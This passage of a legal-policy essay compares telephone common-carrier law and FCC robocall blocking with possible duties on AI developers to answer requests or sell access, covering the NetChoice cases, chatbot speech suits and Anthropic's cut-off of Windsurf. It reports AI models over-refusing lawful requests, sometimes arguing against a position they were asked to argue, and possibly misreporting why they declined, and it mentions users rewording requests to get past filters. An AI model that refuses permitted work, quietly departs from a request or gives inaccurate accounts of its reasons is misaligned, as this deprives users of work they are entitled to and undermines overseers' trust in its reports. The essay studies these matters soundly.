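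Consumer Reports' *FCC Takes Small Step Forward on Robocalls, Two Steps Back* (2018) objected that the ruling would let carriers block texts freely. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, who dissented, complained that it gave consumers "no new ability to prevent robotexts," as quoted in CommLawBlog's *FCC Classifies Texting as an Information Service* (2019). Carriers could filter spam both before and after the ruling.

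The case for filtering spam does not justify Verizon's refusal to give Naral a number for its text messages, because Naral's supporters had asked for them. The FCC could have looked for a rule that protected requested messages and let carriers block the rest. Instead it let carriers decide whether to block either kind, relying on competition and on general consumer and antitrust law. Public pressure got Naral its number almost at once, but a small charity that the newspapers ignored might have waited much longer.

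Texts once had less spam than calls, but that difference has also faded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and robotexts were the scammers' most common way of making contact. Phone companies' freedom to filter texts has not kept texting safe, though the problem might have been worse without filters.

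### Robocalls and the permission to block

Before the texting ruling, the FCC had begun to let telephone companies block some voice calls. In November 2017, it permitted them to block calls that appeared to come from numbers nobody could be using, such as those with area codes that don't exist. According to the FCC's announcement (2017), they could also block calls from a number at its owner's request, which helps when scammers fake the number of an office that only receives calls. Companies were not allowed to block any call to 911.

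Blocking these classes of calls was easy to justify. An honest caller has no reason to display a number that nobody has been assigned, so blocking such calls does honest callers almost no harm. It is harder to justify blocking calls that merely look suspicious. Companies find them with software that looks for patterns typical of unwanted calls, which the FCC calls analytics. The software sometimes blocks a pharmacy or a school by mistake. In 2020 the FCC created a safe harbor for companies that use reasonable analytics along with caller-ID authentication. They are not liable under FCC rules if they block a wanted call by accident.

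The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) lists the main protections for callers that companies must provide in return for permission to block calls. A company must give callers a contact for disputes and update them within 24 hours. If it blocks a call based on analytics, it must also notify the caller immediately. One calling business had told the FCC that it could spend 10 to 20 hours working out who had blocked a single call. The FCC therefore gave companies a year to adopt a standard signal that contains the text "Network Blocked" and contact details.

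The FCC turned some of its permissions into duties. In 2022 it required companies that bring foreign calls into the United States to block calls from numbers on a reasonable "do not originate" list, and in February 2025 it extended this requirement to every US company that handles a call. Companies can choose their own lists within limits, because older equipment can store fewer numbers. Blocking based on analytics remains voluntary. The list requirement now covers texts too, even though the FCC had kept texting out of common carriage to protect carriers' discretion.

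The FCC can also cut off a whole telephone company. It notified one called Belthrough of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025, issued an initial order in February 2026 and reached a final decision soon afterwards. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) explains that Belthrough had failed to respond meaningfully and had kept transmitting calls that impersonated banks and border officials. The companies that received Belthrough's traffic then had to block it.

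The FCC can act more quickly through the Robocall Mitigation Database, where telephone companies must file their plans for preventing illegal calls. On September 2, 2026, the FCC removed 14 companies from the database and gave all the others two days to begin blocking those companies' calls. It had removed nearly 1,400 companies the summer before.

In 2026, the FCC also proposed stricter rules for the database and for vetting companies that obtain phone numbers. The FCC (2026) wants every company that handles a call to "know who it is doing business with" and to be accountable for the traffic it carries. The judges in *Brophy* had said that carriers were neither authorized nor required to investigate the people they served.

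Robocalls are still common despite these measures. The Congressional Research Service reports 4.2 billion in April 2026, or about 13 per person. At that rate, the yearly total would be about 50 billion, well above the 2017 figure, though the total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders and the counts may not be exactly comparable. Scammers change their numbers and methods when companies block them. People who want dangerous help from an AI model can likewise reword their requests, so a developer that could refuse only the kinds of requests on an approved list would always lag behind the new versions.

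### Responsibility for what a company carries

A carrier gives up most of its choice about what it carries, and in return the law mostly does not hold it responsible for the contents. In *Brophy*, the judges said the telephone company did not become a criminal because people who heard racing news over its lines might place illegal bets. By that reasoning, it would be just as guilty for sending newspapers information about upcoming races, which also led people to bet illegally. The judges cited an earlier case in which someone who bought sugar to make illegal whiskey still had to pay for it, even if the merchant knew of the plan.

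The *Sokol* court also protected the telephone company from owing Sokol damages for cutting him off, because the company had acted on the regulator's order, even though that order turned out to be unconstitutional. Mountain Bell had less protection, since it faced possible prosecution for the recordings on its 976 lines. The Ninth Circuit treated that risk as a reason to let the company choose what it carried.

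An AI developer would have trouble claiming a carrier's protection for its model's answers. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence notes that telephone networks are "merely passive pipes," whereas a model produces the content itself. Lawrence, who worked on policy in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, still finds the comparison useful for questions about competition.

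A developer is arguably more like Brophy than like the telephone company, because it compiles information and gives it to people who ask. The judges did not think Brophy had aided the bookmakers either, because racing news was legal and the gambling law punished only what people did with it. That reasoning might protect a developer whose model explained the odds to a gambler, but it would help little if the model gave someone false medical advice, because the answer itself would have caused the harm.

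The developer's claim is stronger where it only sells access. If a business customer uses an API to run a fraud, the developer has supplied a general-purpose tool, as the sugar merchant did. Its claim would be weaker if the model had written the fraudulent messages and the developer's monitoring had flagged them, because the developer would then have known about the particular fraud and helped carry it out.

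Congress could grant developers immunity whether or not they resemble telephone companies. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that there is no single coherent law of common carriage to borrow. Reid separates the questions of which businesses are carriers, which rules they should follow, and how free speech limits those rules. On this view, calling a chatbot a carrier would not by itself give its developer a carrier's immunity.

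The robocall safe harbor protects telephone companies that block calls they should have carried. A developer with a duty to answer would need protection for answering requests it should have refused. That protection would be riskier, because a developer can improve its model's advice and would have less reason to do so if nobody could sue over the results. Excusing a telephone company from responsibility for bad advice given over its lines does the public little harm, because the company could not have improved the advice.

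### A biology question under two sets of rules

Telephone companies have refused service on three grounds. The first is the customer, as when they had to refuse everything from Belthrough. The second is the content, as when Mountain Bell excluded adult messages, whoever sent them. The third is a suspected use, where the company would have accepted the same call from somebody it trusted. Brophy's company tried to cut him off on this ground for supplying bookmakers.

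Suppose someone asks a chatbot what kinds of mutation might help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. The question is lawful, and public health laboratories study it to recognize dangerous strains early. The answer could also help someone make such a strain. No court has applied telephone law to a question like this, so the rest of the example is inference.

Under a strict duty to carry, the developer could not close the user's account over this one question, because the question is at most grounds for suspicion. If the duty covered answers, the model would have to answer, since the question is legal. If the duty covered only access, the developer could do as Mountain Bell did and exclude the topic for everyone, including virologists.

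The developer might prefer to answer most people and refuse only those who seemed dangerous. If a user had already talked about wanting to infect people, a rule like California's, which allowed refusals of illegal uses, would probably permit the refusal. But if the user had only asked a strange series of questions, the developer would be acting on suspicion, which was not enough in *Brophy* or *Shillitani*. Refusing everyone who asked, including virologists, would be legally safer than refusing one user on suspicion, so the law would push the developer toward blanket refusals and over-refusal would increase.

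The alternative is to follow the FCC's approach to robocalls and have a regulator permit refusals one category at a time. The FCC's early categories worked because they covered calls from nonexistent numbers, which honest callers don't use. But biology has hardly any topics that only a criminal would ask about. A regulator could permit refusals of explicit requests for help with an attack, though anyone planning one could stay out of that category by leaving out the motive.

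The developer would therefore need something closer to the permission for reasonable analytics. It could run a filter that estimated risk from the wording of the question, the rest of the conversation and the account's history. The regulator would accept that the filter sometimes made mistakes. The developer could also improve the filter without asking first, which matters because new rules can take years to adopt. In 2023 the FCC asked for comments on extending list-based blocking to every company, and it did not adopt the change until 2025.

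Under similar rules, a refused user would have rights like a blocked caller's. The developer would have to say that a filter had stopped the answer, provide a contact and respond to a complaint within a day. A virologist could get access by proving where they worked. The ban on blocking 911 calls also suggests a class of questions that a model must always answer, such as what to do when a child has swallowed bleach.

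Explaining a refusal also helps people who are trying to get past the filter. The FCC accepts that the notices it requires tell scammers when their calls have failed, but a scam call that gets through reaches only one phone. Someone who wants to make a virus might need only one right answer, and could keep rewording the question until the filter let it through. A sensible rule would require the developer to tell users that it refused a request and how to appeal, but not which words triggered the filter.

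### How often models refuse lawful requests

The benefit of any such rule depends on how many lawful requests models refuse now. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, led a study of eight models from American, European and Chinese companies. They gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation.

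The study found that outright refusals had become rare and that models refused less than in a similar test in 2024. xAI's Grok 4 got a perfect score on the prompts, and the models from Meta and Mistral were also among the most open, but Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused to respond. The study attributes the Chinese models' poor results to state control of AI-generated content, which a duty to answer in American law would not address.

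The study also ranked the models, with Grok 4 scoring 65.2% and Qwen3 21.9%. Because the scores include each company's policies, its openness about training and its support for media literacy, they are not rates of answering, and Mistral's model could rank sixth despite being among the most willing to answer.

Sixty-four prompts is a small number for judging one model. If the prompts were a random sample of controversial questions and a model answered all of them, it could still be refusing almost 5% of such questions, at 95% confidence. That would be a lot of refusals across hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the study.

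The study's prompts were mostly about politics and society, which is a more serious gap for anyone drafting a duty to answer. The results do not show how often models refuse to answer virologists or security researchers, whose questions can be both lawful and dangerous. Requiring models to answer political questions might change little, because most already do, but a law covering every lawful question would have its largest effects in the fields where this study offers the least evidence.

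Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also found modest evidence that models sometimes depart from a request without refusing it. A model asked to argue for a position would sometimes argue against it. Most models were also more likely to produce an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. A telephone company cannot meet its duty to connect a call by putting the caller through to someone else who disagrees with them. But a regulator that counted only refusals would miss similar responses from a model, and a developer required to answer might produce more of them.

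## Must-carry laws for platforms and the constitutional limit on banning refusals

In 2021, Florida and Texas each passed a law to stop the largest social media companies from removing lawful posts. Both laws were challenged under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from the government and, courts have long held, also protects people from being forced to say things they don't want to say. A ban on AI refusals would place a similar requirement on developers, who would probably challenge it on the same ground.

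### Two states against content moderation

Republican leaders in Texas thought the platforms were biased against conservatives, and the Texas Tribune (2024) reported that this belief grew after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. Their law, House Bill 20, covered platforms with over 50 million monthly users in the United States. It barred them from blocking, banning or restricting users because of their viewpoint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. A platform could presumably have removed every post about vaccines, but not just the posts opposing them.

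Florida's law barred platforms from banning political candidates, required them to apply their standards consistently and explain their decisions, and let them change their rules only once every 30 days.

Republicans defended such laws by arguing that the platforms were common carriers, as the Washington Examiner's *Ohio court rules Google could be ‘common carrier’ that can be regulated* noted. On that view, Facebook would have no more right to remove a post than a telephone company has to interrupt a call.

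Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued both states, and the appeals courts disagreed. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, kept most of that state's law blocked. It held that platforms' moderation decisions were probably "protected exercises of editorial judgment" (quoted in FlaglerLive). Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, voted two to one to uphold all of House Bill 20, according to Media Coalition.

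Judge Andrew Oldham, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, regarded removing posts as censorship, not speech. He also accepted the common-carrier argument. He reasoned that because the platforms were in the communications business, accepted anyone who agreed to their standard terms, and had come to be depended on by the public, Texas could forbid them to discriminate between users' opinions.

### What made a business a common carrier

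Lawyers have never agreed on what made a business a common carrier. Under one old test, the answer depended on what the business offered, so a wagon driver who would carry anybody's goods was a common carrier, but one who worked only for a few chosen merchants was not. The platforms said they had never offered to publish everything, because every user had to accept rules about content. Oldham replied that those rules were the same for everyone. Neither argument is satisfying. If a business could escape a carrier's duty just by publishing rules, a railway could do so by publishing a list of passengers it would refuse. But if the rules don't count, a business can become a carrier for a service it never offered.

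Other lawyers have emphasized monopoly, or the privileges that governments gave to railways and utilities. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices that Chicago's grain elevators charged, because it considered the business, which stood between western farmers and eastern buyers, "affected with a public interest." Judges spent decades trying to decide which businesses met that description. In 1934, in a case about milk prices, the Court stopped treating them as a closed category.

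These tests would lead to different results for AI developers, though applying them is guesswork. OpenAI lets almost anyone open a ChatGPT account, so under the test of what a business offers, it might be a carrier with respect to access. But it has never offered to answer every request, and its public Model Spec describes what its models should decline. The result of the monopoly test would depend on how far ahead the leading developer was. The public-interest test would leave the choice largely to legislators. Developers would probably not count as carriers under a test based on government privileges.

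### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). It set aside both appeals court rulings without finally deciding whether either law was valid. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law entirely rather than block a particular use of it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court must first work out everything the law applies to, then weigh the unconstitutional uses against the constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had done this. They had focused on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, although the laws might also cover services such as private messaging.

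The majority rejected the Fifth Circuit's view of how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. It said that when a company uses its own content rules to gather other people's posts into a feed, the feed is the company's expression, and that Texas could not interfere "simply because it would prefer a different mix of messages."

The Court left room for some laws that make companies carry speech. It relied partly on a cable television case from the 1990s, in which it had treated a cable company's choice of stations as expression but still upheld a rule making the company carry local broadcasters. The government wanted to preserve free local television for households without cable, a purpose that did not depend on what the stations said. A state defending a ban on AI refusals would need a purpose that similarly did not depend on what the models say, so it could not justify the ban by arguing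 that they are too left-wing.

In a footnote in *Moody*, the Supreme Court declined to address feeds based only on users' behavior, without regard to content standards. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, therefore read the decision as mainly protecting choices that enforce a platform's guidelines.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and also wrote separately about algorithms, in remarks that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reproduces. If people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them, Barrett thought the First Amendment protects that decision, even if no person checks each deletion. She was less sure about a platform that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine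 what is hateful, because no human may then have made an expressive choice.

Barrett was writing about moderating posts, but the distinction fits refusals rather well. When OpenAI writes a rule into its behavioral specification and trains a model to follow it, the model carries out a choice that people made. Nobody chooses the refusal when training accidentally makes a model decline a harmless chemistry question because it contains the word "reagent." So the developer's constitutional claim is strongest for deliberate refusals and weakest for accidental over-refusal, which developers themselves want to eliminate. A developer that wrote fewer rules and left more refusals to the model's own judgment might have a slightly weaker claim.

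### The lower courts since *Moody*

The Florida case went back to the trial court, and its progress there shows how slow this kind of litigation can be. Five years after the state passed its law, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida issued its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that many uses of the law were clearly unconstitutional but could not strike it down without a trial. Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that the judge would hear the case without a jury in September. An injunction had kept most of the disputed provisions from taking effect in the meantime. In Texas, the trade associations filed a new complaint, in which CCIA (2025) argued that the Supreme Court had already found the main uses of House Bill 20 unconstitutional.

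Florida argued that algorithms, not people, choose what users see. The judge disagreed, because people write the standards and set up the algorithms that apply them. The First Amendment therefore covers feeds that mix human rules with automated ranking. But he thought Barrett's point might matter later, when a court decides whether the state's reasons are good enough. A platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them scrolling might have to accept more regulation.

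Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in San Jose went further in August 2026, when he refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for children. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had asked him to block it, but he found that they had not shown their feeds to be expressive. He wrote that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" to predict what a user will enjoy was not an expressive judgment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticizes the ruling, arguing that recommending speech is as much an editorial act as removing it.

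The two judges disagree less than it seems, because the Florida case centered on rules against certain content and the California case on predictions about users. A refusal policy looks more like the Florida rules, because it applies to everyone and the developer usually writes it in advance.

*Moody* has also made it harder to get an early injunction. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction against a Mississippi law because the trial judge had not studied the law's full range of applications. The same court affirmed an injunction against a Texas child-safety law in July 2026, according to NetChoice. In October, however, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The court thought the ban affected speech but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner," according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing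 it to enforce law that targets social* (2026). A broad law against AI refusals could similarly take effect while developers were still listing everything it covered, from political essays to spreadsheet formulas. A developer could avoid some of that work by challenging only the law's effect on its own product.

### Google Search and broadband

In 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, tried the common-carrier argument without a new law by asking a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier. The Ohio Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021) stressed that nearly all Ohioans who used the internet used Google, and that they needed no contract and paid no fee.

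The judge let the claim go forward in 2022 but rejected it in August 2025. He held that Google did not transport anyone's property and did not claim to provide its results indifferently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG’s Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025). Those holdings decided the case, so he did not rule on Google's free-speech defense, as the company's law firm, Jones Day (2025), points out.

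An Ohio appeals court agreed in June 2026, in a ruling that *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (Goldman, 2026) quotes at length. The court distinguished the query a user sends to Google from the results page Google creates and sends back. Even if Google had to accept every query fairly, the state's complaint was about the results page, and carriers "do not create the cargo they transport." The court added that calling Google a carrier would not avoid the First Amendment problem, since the state would still be regulating Google's editorial judgments.

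This reasoning applies even more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot writes its reply, while a page of search results consists largely of links to other people's work. The judges also noted that Google Search is free, so they had no price to review. That reason does not apply to AI developers, who charge business customers for API access. A court could compare what two of those customers paid without reading any of the model's answers. The Ohio ruling is therefore a much better argument against a duty to answer than against a duty to sell access on equal terms.

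Federal broadband rules failed for a simpler reason. In 2024 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which let it apply common-carrier duties and forbid internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the rules in January 2025. It held that broadband is an information service, because it gives customers the ability to retrieve and use information, so those duties could not apply. The court did not defer to the FCC's view because the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law six months earlier.

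Broadband providers mostly move data that other people wrote, so the ruling makes it even less likely that the FCC could impose carrier duties on a chatbot under present law. Congress could change the classification by statute, but it could not remove a First Amendment objection that way. The ruling did not strike down state laws such as California's rules for internet providers.

### Is a model's answer anybody's speech?

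Developers would argue that a behavioral specification is much like a platform's community standards, because people at each company decide what the model should say and decline to say, and companies differ in what they choose. Their constitutional claim may be stronger than Facebook's, since the platform laws concerned posts that users had already written, while a duty to answer would make the developer's product compose something new.

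The closest precedent may be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Her websites were made to order, as a chatbot's answers are. The decision protected her choice of what to create but did not give businesses a general right to turn away customers because of who they are. Applied to AI, it would give more protection to a refusal to write something than to a refusal to open an account.

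Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that the alternative, letting a government decide what models may say, would be worse. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar warning that, without First Amendment protection, a government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued for protection in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025).

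Opponents, including TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, reply that models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. This argument is persuasive for an individual sentence, which no employee saw or planned, but less so for a refusal that dozens of employees discussed, wrote down and trained the model to make.

Judges began to face the issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage," as the Free Speech Center reported. In the same *Order*, she let Garcia sue over defects in the app's design, as one might over a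 faulty product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman highlights the words "at this stage," which left Conway free to decide otherwise once there was more evidence. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so she never had to settle the speech question.

Conway did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. That right would help a developer challenge a state ban on certain answers. It would help little against a ban on refusals, because a user who wants an answer is hardly worse off when the law requires one. A court that followed Conway and went no further might therefore protect models' answers but not their refusals. To protect refusals, developers would need to show that the refusals were their own expression.

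A developer that calls its model's output its own speech when a state tries to regulate it may find it harder to disown that speech when somebody sues for libel. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon learned the story was untrue, according to the ABA Journal. In July 2026, however, a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

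Even if AI output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect some of it. A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense. She replies that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courts have long allowed liability for some speech that is part of a crime, so a court could reject OpenAI's defense without ruling that chatbot output is not speech.

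### Three possible statutes

A state law that banned widely used models from refusing any lawful request would make developers produce text they had decided not to produce, so it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The state's best defense would be the cable case. It could argue that people need these models for work and study, and that the law would apply regardless of what they asked for. But the cable company controlled the only wire into the house, while someone refused by ChatGPT can try another company's model or an open-weight one. The law would also require answers to lawful questions about making viruses more dangerous, and it is hard to see what public interest that would serve.

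A narrower law would be easier for the state to defend. It could require developers to sell accounts and API access to anyone, or forbid them from cutting off a customer for competing with them. Such rules affect a developer's business more than its message, although a developer might still object to supplying a propaganda outlet, for example.

A law requiring equal treatment of political viewpoints would probably be harder to defend in court, though it sounds more modest. It might require a model that writes a campaign speech for a Democrat to write an equally good one for a Republican. This is close to what Texas demanded of the platforms, and the motive would probably be the same. The Florida judge treated the governor's statement on signing that state's law as evidence that it aimed to curb a supposed liberal bias, and legislators who complained about "woke AI" would supply similar evidence.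 A government has more freedom to set such terms when it buys a model for its own staff than when it regulates the models everyone uses.

Vagueness is another problem. The Florida judge doubted that platforms could obey a duty to apply their standards consistently, because consistency is "often in the eye of the beholder." Another clause barred them from ranking candidates' posts above or below other posts, which is impossible in a feed. A chatbot comparing two candidates also has to mention one first. Because its answers vary, a prosecutor could find an unequal pair of answers by asking often enough. Even if a statute applied only to average results, someone would still have to decide which views were opposites and which speeches were equally good.

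A law requiring developers to publish their refusal rules has the best chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. In its 2022 ruling on Florida's law, the Eleventh Circuit thought the state could probably require platforms to publish their standards and announce changes. It would not let the state limit changes to one every 30 days or demand an explanation of every moderation decision. The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside, so it no longer binds anyone, but it suggests which disclosure rules judges might accept. The Ohio judges also mentioned transparency as a possible aim for narrow legislation.

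If courts drew the same line for AI, a state could require companies to publish their terms, as a tariff does, but not to wait before changing them. Developers could then make safety updates immediately, as long as they disclosed them. Courts might treat a requirement to explain individual decisions differently for AI than for platforms. Platforms remove so many posts that explaining each removal would be a heavy burden, whereas a chatbot can easily add a sentence of explanation to a refusal. However, a model may not be able to report accurately why it declined.

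Even disclosure laws can violate the First Amendment. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force them to take positions on contested subjects. A law requiring a developer to disclose its existing rules would be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring it to say whether those rules cover "misinformation."

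All of this is American law. Many other constitutions protect free speech but let courts weigh a company's freedom against the rights of the people who depend on it. In 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a far-right party's page until after the European election, because losing the page during the campaign could have seriously harmed the party. A country with that approach might be able to require AI models to answer, or at least require a hearing before a company bans a user, where an American state could not.

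## The AI neutrality proposal and Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf

American courts would probably accept a law about who can buy access to a model more readily than a law about what the model must answer. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) drafts an access law that would require developers to treat similar business customers alike. Its main example is Windsurf, a company that lost most of its access to Anthropic's Claude models in less than a week.

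### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf makes an AI coding tool. By April 2025, its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was discussing buying it for about $3 billion. Windsurf recommended Claude to its users, although Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. In early May, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a deal.

On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Claude 3.7 models. Mohan said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice, according to *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025). Windsurf's own announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its new owner, Cognition, said the notice was "less than a week."

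Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for all the capacity it needed. It found some Claude capacity through other suppliers, but not enough, so it removed the affected models from its free plan and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Its users could still reach Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf, so Anthropic was still willing to serve the same programmers if they bought access directly.

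An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships." Two days after Mohan's announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," although OpenAI did not own Windsurf at the time and never acquired it. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which new infrastructure from Amazon would ease, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

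The deal collapsed in July, partly because of Windsurf's concerns about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. On July 16, two days after news of that purchase, Cognition announced that all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. New computers may have helped, but the timing suggests that Anthropic cared more about who would own Windsurf.

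### The draft law, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan modeled their first clause on the telephone statute's ban on unjust discrimination. It would bar a developer from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in price or service. The clause lists speed, uptime, rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send in a given period) and the model versions a customer can use. The list matters because a developer can hurt a customer without closing its account. If Anthropic had kept Windsurf connected but made every answer ten seconds slower, programmers would have left anyway.

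The draft does not define "similarly situated," so a regulator or a court would have to decide which differences between customers count. Two coding companies might buy the same amount of service, but one lets anonymous users access the model while the other checks its users' identities. The model's developer would want to treat those companies differently, but could do so only if a judge considered it reasonable.

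The same clause covers customers that the developer owns, invests in or has a partnership with. OpenAI's startup fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models. Under the draft, OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than it gives Harvey's competitors without a good reason. The clause applies less clearly to a developer's in-house products. Claude Code is part of Anthropic and arguably isn't a "customer", although Ramzanali and Rajan clearly want the rule to cover a developer's own uses.

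Another clause bans particular practices outright. When computing power is scarce, a developer may not favor its affiliates. It may not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once, and it may not use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer's app. It also may not bundle access to a model with a product the model doesn't need. Read literally, this last ban might stop Google from selling a subscription that combines Gemini with extra email storage, even if customers could also buy Gemini alone.

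Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and on denying service. This requirement is much lighter than a tariff, because a developer could post a new safety rule and enforce it immediately. The draft also doesn't require developers to warn customers before cutting them off, so a few days' warning would have been enough if Anthropic had had a lawful reason to cut off Windsurf.

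It is unclear whether "denial of service" includes a model's refusal to answer a request. If it does, developers would have to publish their refusal policies, as OpenAI already largely does in its Model Spec. In either case, the draft does not require a model to answer any request.

The draft's definitions need more work. It sets no size threshold, and it defines foundation models to include any AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, so a two-person company selling a spam filter would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI. These problems are fixable, since Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a sample and leave enforcement for Congress to work out.

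### The faulty security exception

The exceptions share an opening phrase, under which nothing in the law "shall be construed to require" a developer to do certain things. A developer would not have to provide access to a company that is controlled by a foreign adversary or that the government has listed as a security risk. It also would not have to obstruct good-faith compliance with other laws, and both exceptions make sense.

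Joined to its opening phrase, the third clause means only that the law does not require a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" or to prevent security incidents. No other part of the draft would have required this anyway. A developer worried about criminals needs permission to turn some customers away, and the clause does not give it.

Ramzanali and Rajan obviously meant something else, because in their main text they call for exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and they accept that a developer may refuse terrorists and slow down spammers. A judge might reach the same result through the word "unreasonable," since cutting off a fraudster is reasonable. But the developer would then have to defend its decision under a vague general standard, which an exception is meant to spare it from doing.

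A better clause would say that the law does not prohibit a developer from taking reasonable, good-faith steps against malicious activity. It would need the word "reasonable" because otherwise a developer could call any competitor a security risk.

### Windsurf and a uniform refusal rule under the draft

No legislature has enacted the draft, so how it would work in practice is a matter of interpretation. Ramzanali and Rajan say it would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access, charging it more or slowing it down. They are probably right, since Windsurf wanted to pay and Anthropic did not publicly accuse it of misusing Claude. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

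Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to other coding companies. If a court accepted that argument, a neutrality rule would not protect the customers most likely to need it. If the court rejected it, OpenAI itself could presumably demand access to Claude on the same terms as everyone else, the outcome Kaplan found odd.

A refusal rule that applied to every customer, like Mountain Bell's ban on adult messages, would usually comply with the draft, even if it covered something as harmless as horoscopes. Neutrality would therefore do almost nothing to reduce over-refusal.

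A uniform rule can still affect customers very differently. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. That hardly matters to a recipe app, but it is a serious problem for a company that tests banks' defenses. The draft covers "indirect" discrimination, so the security company could try to sue. It would probably lose if the developer's own security product followed the same rule, and would have a better case if that product didn't.

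### Vetted access to cybersecurity models

Developers now give some customers more capable models than others. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Only about 40 organizations had access at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to be able to fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model.

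OpenAI gave access to more people but checked who they were. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the company expanded its own program that month to thousands of verified security professionals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI reasoned that the same request can be defensive or criminal, so access should depend on who is making it.

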